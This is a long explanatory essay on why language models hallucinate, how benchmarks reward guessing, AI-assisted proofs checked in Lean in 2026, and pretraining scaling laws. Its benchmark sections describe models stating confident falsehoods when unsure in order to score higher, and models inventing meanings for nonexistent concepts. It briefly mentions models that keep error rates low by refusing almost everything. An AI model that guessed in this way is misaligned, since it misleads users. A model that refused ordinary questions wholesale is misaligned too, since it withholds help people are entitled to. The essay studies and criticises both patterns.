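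LeCun holds that nobody can make autoregressive models factual. Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that hallucinations come from how models are trained and tested, not from writing one token at a time. In their account, pretraining makes a model imitate text that contains facts it cannot know, and the usual tests then reward it for guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

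A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) extend this idea to language models. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday. Of these, 800 are about famous people whose birthdays appear many times, and 200 are about people whose birthday appears only once. The Good-Turing method estimates what share of the next 1,000 such statements will be about people who are not in the training text at all. Its estimate is the share of statements seen exactly once, here 20%. One-off mentions have been common so far, so they will probably stay common.

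A model could avoid all mistakes by repeating only the birthdays in its training text. But those birthdays account for only 80% of real birthday statements, so the model would write each one 25% too often. To be calibrated, it must make about 20% of its birthday statements about people missing from the text. Nothing in the text distinguishes their real birthdays from the 364 wrong dates, so nearly all of these statements will be false. Memorising the 200 single mentions perfectly doesn't help, because they are only used to estimate how many birthdays are missing.

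Kalai and Vempala prove that, with 99% probability over the choice of n training documents,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

They had in mind statements such as who ate what for lunch, where and why, which have vastly more false versions than true ones. For birthdays, the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound useless. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues has a sharper version, which for N training examples about birthdays becomes

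error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

If a perfectly calibrated model is trained on 100 million examples and 20% of the facts appear only once, it must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated method that is wrong only about 20% of the time, so the bound cannot be much higher. In this version of the result, the errors remain even if the training text contains honest "I don't know" answers.

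The proofs apply only to facts that follow no pattern. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, Kalai and Vempala's main result treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true on average, and a weaker version allows some to be more likely than others by a limited factor. Neither version accounts for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about country capitals, which appear often in the training text.

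Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, even though models should get most books and articles right too, since websites and catalogues list their titles repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the network may lack the capacity to store so many titles reliably.

### Writing is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues derive their bound from a more general result, which links writing true statements to recognising them. Take a test in which half the statements are true ones from real text and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, one divided by the number of possible falsehoods. Then

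error rate in writing ≥ 2 · (error rate in judging) − (true statements / false statements) − miscalibration

To see where the 2 comes from, suppose that 20% of real text consists of true statements that the model rates below the threshold. True statements are half of the test, so the model misjudges 10% of it. If the model is calibrated, it also writes statements from below the threshold 20% of the time. Almost all of these are false, because there are few true statements to choose from and the model gives each a tiny probability. The model therefore writes false statements almost 20% of the time, about twice the rate at which it misjudges statements on the test.

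This also covers errors that don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought and got the correct answer, one.

Calibration comes from the training objective. If a model gave its most likely statements too much probability overall, lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove the imbalance. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, as one would expect if the later training moves a model away from imitating text.

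This argument does not depend on generating text one word at a time. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the paper, emphasizes next-word prediction more than the 2025 version did, but the theorem still covers any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, including one that writes a whole document at once.

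One objection is that once a model has written "Adam Kalai was born on", the sentence is hard to finish without stating a date, even if the model hasn't learned the right one. Kalai and Vempala concede that real transformers may lack the computation to detect this problem in advance, so generating from left to right could add some errors to those in the theorem. A reasoning model can reduce these added errors by checking whether it can recall the date before it begins its answer.

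### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims much more broadly that no computable language model can avoid hallucination, however developers build or train it. The proof starts with a numbered list of models, such as all those that run in polynomial time, and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then defines the true answer to each question as something other than the answer from the model with the same number, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. If the true answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models, model 5 is wrong about question 5 and every later question, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

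The proof assumes that every question has exactly one correct output and that any other output is a hallucination, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is the correct output. The truth can also be any computable function, including one constructed to contradict the models, so the proof can't be used to estimate how often a model will be wrong about medicine or history.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) stresses that the result holds for any architecture and training procedure. The result also applies to every other computer program, so it is not a reason to replace transformers.

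Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million characters would make infinitely many errors, but people would almost never encounter one. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that good enough training data can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, given some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. They assume nothing about how answers relate to questions, so in the worst case the data must cover nearly every question people are likely to ask. They answer Xu and colleagues, but don't offer a practical way to build a model that rarely hallucinates.

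Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. A program could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood. It would also be badly calibrated as an imitation of real text, but an assistant doesn't have to state facts such as birthdays as often as real text does.

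### Why models keep guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, and several methods do reduce hallucinations. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the most influential tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a random guess at someone's birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

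*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, reports that o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. More than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong, and GPT-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors. But o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly, so it would place higher on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy.

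Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. With a confidence of 80%, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 · 3 = 0.2 points on average. With 70%, it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 · 3 = −0.2, and the model should abstain. A threshold of 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points, and a threshold of 0 gives the usual scoring.

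Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. The newer idea is to state the penalty in the prompts of mainstream AI benchmarks, so that a model can take it into account when deciding whether to guess or decline to answer.

The 2026 paper tests the incentive by having a model answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy and penalty scores.

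| SimpleQA (%) | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, the check improved every model's score. This is good evidence that ordinary scoring favours guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in released models comes from developers trying to raise such scores.

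Telling the models the penalty also didn't make them careful enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Knowledge and restraint in 2026 models

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures knowledge and guessing separately in its test *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining does not lower the score. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not answer correctly.

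When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By the following spring, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 44. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67.

Models reach their net scores in very different ways. The wrong answers in this table are again calculated from published figures, as are the hallucination rates of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.2. The figures for Fable 5 and 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

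| AA-Omniscience (%) | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised test) | 79 | 12 | about 57 |

Fable 5.2 gave a wrong answer to about one question in eight. That is far better than earlier models, but it still gave wrong answers more often than it declined to answer. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have a hallucination rate of only 4%, so a leading developer can train models to decline rather than guess.

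A low rate is not enough by itself, because a model can achieve it by refusing almost everything. On the older version of the test, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested smaller open models on nonexistent concepts and found that those that abstained most often also tended to abstain more on real ones.

*PhantomBench* also shows that models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what an invented concept meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. Models therefore made up many of the explanations even though they could recognise that the concept was unfamiliar.

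Developers' own figures can be hard to interpret. OpenAI first reported hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within hours, the company changed these to 2% and 9.4%, as Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported. The apparent improvement grew from about threefold to almost fivefold. OpenAI said the corrections were meant to give the best estimate of performance, and it later changed the metric again.

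### Larger models, reasoning and search

Larger models usually have fewer gaps in their knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) finds a strong relationship between size and accuracy among models with published weights. If larger and smaller models guessed equally often when they didn't know an answer, the larger ones would make fewer false statements.

But how often a model guesses can also change. Claude Opus 5 had a better AA-Omniscience score than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%, because it answered more often when unsure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Fable 5, but also more wrong ones.

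The evidence on whether reasoning reduces hallucination is mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported in 2024 that the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help them detect when they lacked an answer. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, guessed at almost everything. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, claims that reasoning modes double or triple hallucination in all model families.

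Fable 5.2 doesn't fit that claim. When Artificial Analysis raised the model's reasoning effort from high to the maximum, accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, while wrong answers stayed at 12–13% of all questions. Reasoning gives a model the chance to check its answer, but whether it then abstains probably depends on what its training rewarded.

Search deals more directly with missing facts. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's context, so the model can copy a date instead of recalling it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which this reduced hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a database built only from the training text could help with facts the network stores badly.

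Having the right document doesn't guarantee a faithful answer. CodingFleet lists hallucination rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 12% for Claude Opus 4.7 on Vectara's test, in which models summarise a text they are given. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for such errors, since a checker can compare the summary with its source and reject any mismatch. Search also can't find a birthday that nobody has published, and when it finds nothing, the usual scoring still rewards a guess.

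### What a different architecture would change

The causes differ in where they come from, and only some would go away with a new architecture.

| Cause of the falsehood | Where it belongs | Would another architecture avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing from the training text | Data, and an objective that rewards imitating such text | No, if developers train it to match the same text |
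| The training text is wrong | Data | No |
| The model stores a common fact badly | Network | Possibly, with more capacity or a separate database |
| Tokens hide the letters of a word | The network's input | Yes, if it reads letters, but written reasoning also helps |
| The model learned a fact in only one direction, as in the reversal curse | Mostly the objective | Only if its training also covers the other direction |
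| The model guesses when unsure | Scoring and later training | No, if developers reward it in the same way |

Scoring whole texts would not by itself stop the energy-based models LeCun prefers from stating false birthdays. Each such model has an autoregressive counterpart that assigns the same probabilities to texts, and so would state false birthdays just as often.

Changing the scoring requires no new architecture, and at least one evaluator has begun to do it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's general index of model ability, so confident errors now lower a model's overall ranking in that index.

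## Research problems solved by language models with checkers and search

A language model that guesses too readily does less harm when a program can reject its wrong guesses. Developers have used this approach in planning, programming and mathematics, and in the autumn of 2026 it helped settle several famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. These results are the strongest evidence that systems built on language models can reason. The model's share of the credit, relative to the software and people around it, varies from case to case.

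### Proposing and checking in a loop

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step against fixed logical rules. Suppose a language model has to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. It writes the numbers as 2k and 2m and proposes that their sum is twice k · m. Lean rejects the step and returns the equation it could not establish, 2k + 2m = 2(k · m). The surrounding software adds this message to the model's context, the model changes k · m to k + m, and Lean accepts the proof. On a hard problem, this loop may run thousands of times before a proof passes or the budget runs out.

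The method relies on checking being much easier than finding. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being correct, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof. On average, about 5 would be correct and 495 wrong, and without a checker someone would have to read them all to find the correct ones. But if each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, 500 attempts have only a 0.05% chance of producing a correct proof, and even a perfect checker hardly helps.

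Checking each step saves far more work than checking only complete proofs. If a proof has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, only 0.5% of complete attempts will be correct, so the model needs about 194 attempts on average. If a checker catches each wrong step immediately and the model retries it, the model needs only about 56 steps in total. This calculation overstates the benefit, because Lean can verify that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof.

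### LLM-Modulo, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

| System | What the model proposes | What checks it | What goes back to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Modulo | A whole plan | A plan validator and other critics | A list of the plan's faults |
| AlphaProof | The next step of a proof | Lean | What remains to be proved |
| AlphaEvolve | A change to a program | A scoring program | The best programs so far, with their scores |

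Kambhampati, who holds that language models retrieve plans rather than construct them, proposed LLM-Modulo in 2024. In this system, a language model proposes plans and critics check them. Some critics are ordinary programs that accept only valid plans. GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of Blocksworld problems on its own, and 82% with up to 15 rounds of feedback from a validator. In the Mystery version, which renames the actions, it solved only about 10% with feedback. The validator worked equally well on both versions, but GPT-4 rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan when the words were unfamiliar.

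Google DeepMind's AlphaProof pairs a transformer of about 3 billion parameters with a tree search. The network suggests next steps and estimates how much of the proof remains, and the search explores promising branches more. DeepMind trained the network by reinforcement learning on about 80 million Lean problems, rewarding finished proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system needed up to three days per problem. A later agent, which also checks each step in Lean, solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

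AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, suits problems whose answers a program can score. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and other mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work. Encouraging the model in the prompt also seemed to help, though the team does not know why.

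### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its zeros, apart from a well-understood series, lie on one line. If true, this would give the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value.

Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026, but an unreleased research version made progress on a related question. It raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), lists the model as author and credits it with the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the work.

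On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. According to his announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods from a simpler setting and steered the work towards a comparable situation for the primes. Claude then supplied much of the rest. An older proof of a related theorem uses polynomials that vanish several times over at the same point, a technique with no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, identifies the decisive idea as imitating this technique with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge credits that idea to Claude.

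The work took about six weeks and started from a result that OpenAI published on 6 October. Alpöge's timeline lists only the ingredients of the proof, so it does not show how many attempts failed.

One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that its final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, with no altered definitions. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, working from an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)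 that a second kernel went through 1,484,729 declarations without finding an error.

The original code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. If a model wrote that many without checking, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be only 44%. The finished proof is not evidence that Claude rarely makes mistakes, because Lean could reject them along the way. But Lean could not identify which true statements in number theory would be useful.

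Lean also accepts proofs that are hard to read. A prose version runs to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Alpöge first gave the length as 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers. Its 265-page draft of 22 November relied on 13 statements that it did not prove.

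### Two theorems in computer science

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. Volker Strassen lowered the upper bound on it to 2.81 in 1969, and later researchers lowered it to about 2.371. Many expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts how a model at OpenAI got the bound below 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 9/4 means about a billion operations, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method.

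After the discovery, Rafael Pass found an independent proof of the faster method, and other mathematicians extended it to every number system in which division works. Shpilka (2026) explained the method for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

The lower bound is better evidence of reasoning than the faster method. It covers every possible algorithm, so a system like AlphaEvolve could not establish it by trying algorithms and scoring them. The proof supposes that some algorithm has an exponent below 9/4. Using this algorithm repeatedly would shrink certain networks that test whether the words in a list are all different. Eventually they would be smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem, which is a contradiction. The argument takes 111 pages and draws on companion papers. The Lean version proves the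 exponent for methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the written version also allows division.

In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot find the answer with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical one needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean has certified this proof too. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who proposed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also read and understood it.

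### About 4,000 problems from one model

OpenAI's release of 6 October gives a better idea of how often a model fails than reports of single successes do, because the company also disclosed how many problems it had tried. An unreleased model attempted about 4,000 open research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9% of the total. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems tried.

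Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, which they think rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents used earlier. They also find that only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others are general proofs.

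A large outside search therefore does not explain most of these results. But even from a single prompt, an agent can draft and discard many arguments in three hours. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten results.

In September, the same unreleased model had produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. Even the human contribution to that solution is disputed. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumours among mathematicians about the proof's origins, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

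The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts because of a sign error; none had a Lean proof. By 10 October, it had also repaired 14 others, so at least 17 of the 722 needed withdrawal or repair. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. They report that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) later gave about 45% for the papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the rest "could have issues".

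The success rate doesn't show what the model did on the roughly 3,600 other problems. It may have reported that it found no proof, or it may have written confident false proofs that OpenAI had to filter out. Anyone using such a model without a checker would need to know which it did.

### Physics problems with only an answer to check

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Each was well defined, and a typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. Astra got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, until the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions.

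A model cannot recall an unpublished answer, and it is hard to get the result of a long calculation right by luck. But only the final answer is scored, so a model would earn full marks for a derivation that a proof checker would reject, such as one in which two mistakes cancel out or an unjustified step happens to hold.

With only 50 problems, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to almost 100%. This range matters for longer work, where unchecked errors compound. If each calculation has a 98% chance of being right, ten in a row would all be right 82% of the time, but at 89% this falls to 31%.

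### Dividing the credit

In principle, a program could find a proof of any provable theorem without intelligence, by listing all possible proofs in order of length and having Lean test each one. But with just 20 options at each step, there are about 10⁶⁵ proofs of 50 steps. The model chooses steps well enough that the search can finish. GPT-4's failure in Mystery Blocksworld shows how little a checker achieves when the model chooses poorly. Lean is more than a decade old, so its existence cannot explain why so many results arrived in 2026.

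Some of the checker's work probably now happens during training. AlphaProof needed a tree search and days of computation for each Olympiad problem, while OpenAI's later model usually needed one prompt. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that pass a check, so a model can learn habits that once had to come from an outside search, and its skill comes partly from the checkers used in training.

These results show that language-model systems can do new multi-step reasoning. No system could have retrieved a proof that the exponent is 9/4 from the literature, where many researchers expected it to be 2. The proofs build on known methods, and the Riemann proof is based on an argument for a related theorem, but human proofs usually build on earlier work too.

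Criticism of the models' reliability is better supported. A proof that passes Lean is correct even if the model failed a thousand times first, so it is little evidence of the model's chance of success on one attempt. Much useful work also has no checker like Lean, and results are weaker on tasks that need judgement. Mowshowitz gives an example in which Claude was asked for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated, without considering that the proof might already exist. One bad forecast is weak evidence about forecasting in general, but no program could have rejected this one in advance.

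It is harder to say what the results mean for the transformer, because outsiders do not know the design of the internal OpenAI and Anthropic models behind the proofs of late 2026, though DeepMind has published AlphaProof's design. The OpenAI and Anthropic models may be ordinary transformers that generate text strictly from left to right, or they may reuse their layers or do part of their reasoning without generating tokens. LeCun objects to one way of generating text, so the 2026 proofs count against his objection only if these models work that way.

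## Pretraining: scaling laws, data supply and reports of a plateau

Critics also argue that making language models larger now does little to improve them. This view spread in late 2024, when staff at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told reporters that their next models were falling short of expectations. Judging whether a model has fallen short requires an estimate of how much its extra size should have improved it, and researchers have had formulas for that since 2020.

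### What ten times the computation buys

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They described the final loss with one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because most texts could continue in more than one way. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

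Their constants turned out to fit poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 · N · D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. According to a formula from 2020, a developer with ten times the budget should use a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat Gopher, which had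 used the same computing budget for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The refitted formula gives a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla and 2.000 for Gopher.

The table starts with Chinchilla and shows three successive tenfold increases in the compute budget, all at 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best ratio under the new fit.

| Operations | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
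|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.025 | 0.021 | 1.863 |

Successive tenfold increases lower the loss by 0.053, 0.035 and 0.023. Each removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor of 1.817, so the law itself predicts diminishing returns. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* argues that complaints about diminishing returns are meaningful only if results are worse than the known power laws predict.

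A drop of 0.053 also matters more than it seems. Over a 1,000-token text it adds up to 53, so the larger model gives the whole text a probability about 10²³ times as high.

The formula is a rough guide at the scale of today's models. The standard error of the floor is 0.03, and the predicted loss in the last row is only 0.046 above the floor. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also finds that the formula predicts large training runs poorly from small ones, and does worse as the gap in compute grows. A very large model may therefore miss its forecast because the forecast was wrong.

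### Orion and GPT-4.5

The reports of a plateau in late 2024 concerned three models. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of the press coverage, OpenAI's Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google staff described slower progress than expected on the next Gemini, and Anthropic delayed Claude 3.5 Opus.

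Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start his own company, said that after an age of scaling, "we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". That December, he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded to the reports of a plateau by saying, "There is no wall." Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no sign of levelling off but said progress could stop at any time.

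The reports about Orion are compatible with the scaling law still holding. A model's size is fixed during a training run, so only the data penalty falls. Most of the improvement comes early, because the last three quarters of the run quadruple the number of tokens but lower the data penalty by only about 40%.

The comparison with GPT-3 and GPT-4 has a similar problem. GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much computation as GPT-3, but by outside estimates Orion used only about 10 times as much as GPT-4. Chinchilla's budget was within a factor of two of GPT-3's, so the table gives a rough idea of the gains to expect. The hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.088, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.023, about a quarter as much. But OpenAI's staff also knew the scaling laws, and may have been disappointed for reasons the reports did not mention.

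OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, rates it at 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A straight line through the record-setting models without reasoning training gives 135.6 for that date, so GPT-4.5 was two points, or about four months, ahead of the trend. The 90% interval for its score (134.9 to 139.4) includes the trend value, but the result shows no sign of a stall in pretraining.

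GPT-4.5 still disappointed, because reasoning models had already overtaken it:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning training) | December 2024 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (V3 with reasoning training) | January 2025 | 139.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 141.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 (no reasoning training) | 27 February 2025 | 137.6 |

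Reasoning training had raised DeepSeek's model by 6.6 points, more than models without it gain in a year on trend. Less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5's release, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 137.5, almost the same as GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run, probably because of its size. The technical notes page *GPT 4.5* puts the model's price at 15 times GPT-4o's for input and 10 times for output. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

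### Three meanings of a wall

People who say that pretraining has hit a wall may be making any of three claims:

- The law bends, so that loss falls more slowly than the formula predicts.
- Laboratories stop increasing the computation they spend on pretraining.
- A given fall in loss buys less useful ability than it used to.

Ord, who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, has debated these claims with Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware. Ord thinks the scaling law may well hold, but he argues that the annual growth in pretraining compute for leading models dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase has become less valuable. One possible reason is that developers had already trained on all the books and were left with material like Reddit comments. He estimates that the boost from pretraining has roughly halved since before GPT-4.

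Nesov disputes that pretraining slowed down. Hardly any public model released between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the end of 2024 used more pretraining compute than GPT-4, so there was little scaling to judge. He thinks Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in November 2025, were the first models to use substantially more pretraining compute for greater ability and to combine it with up-to-date reasoning training. He guesses from the hardware available in 2024 that they used about 8 to 15 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4.

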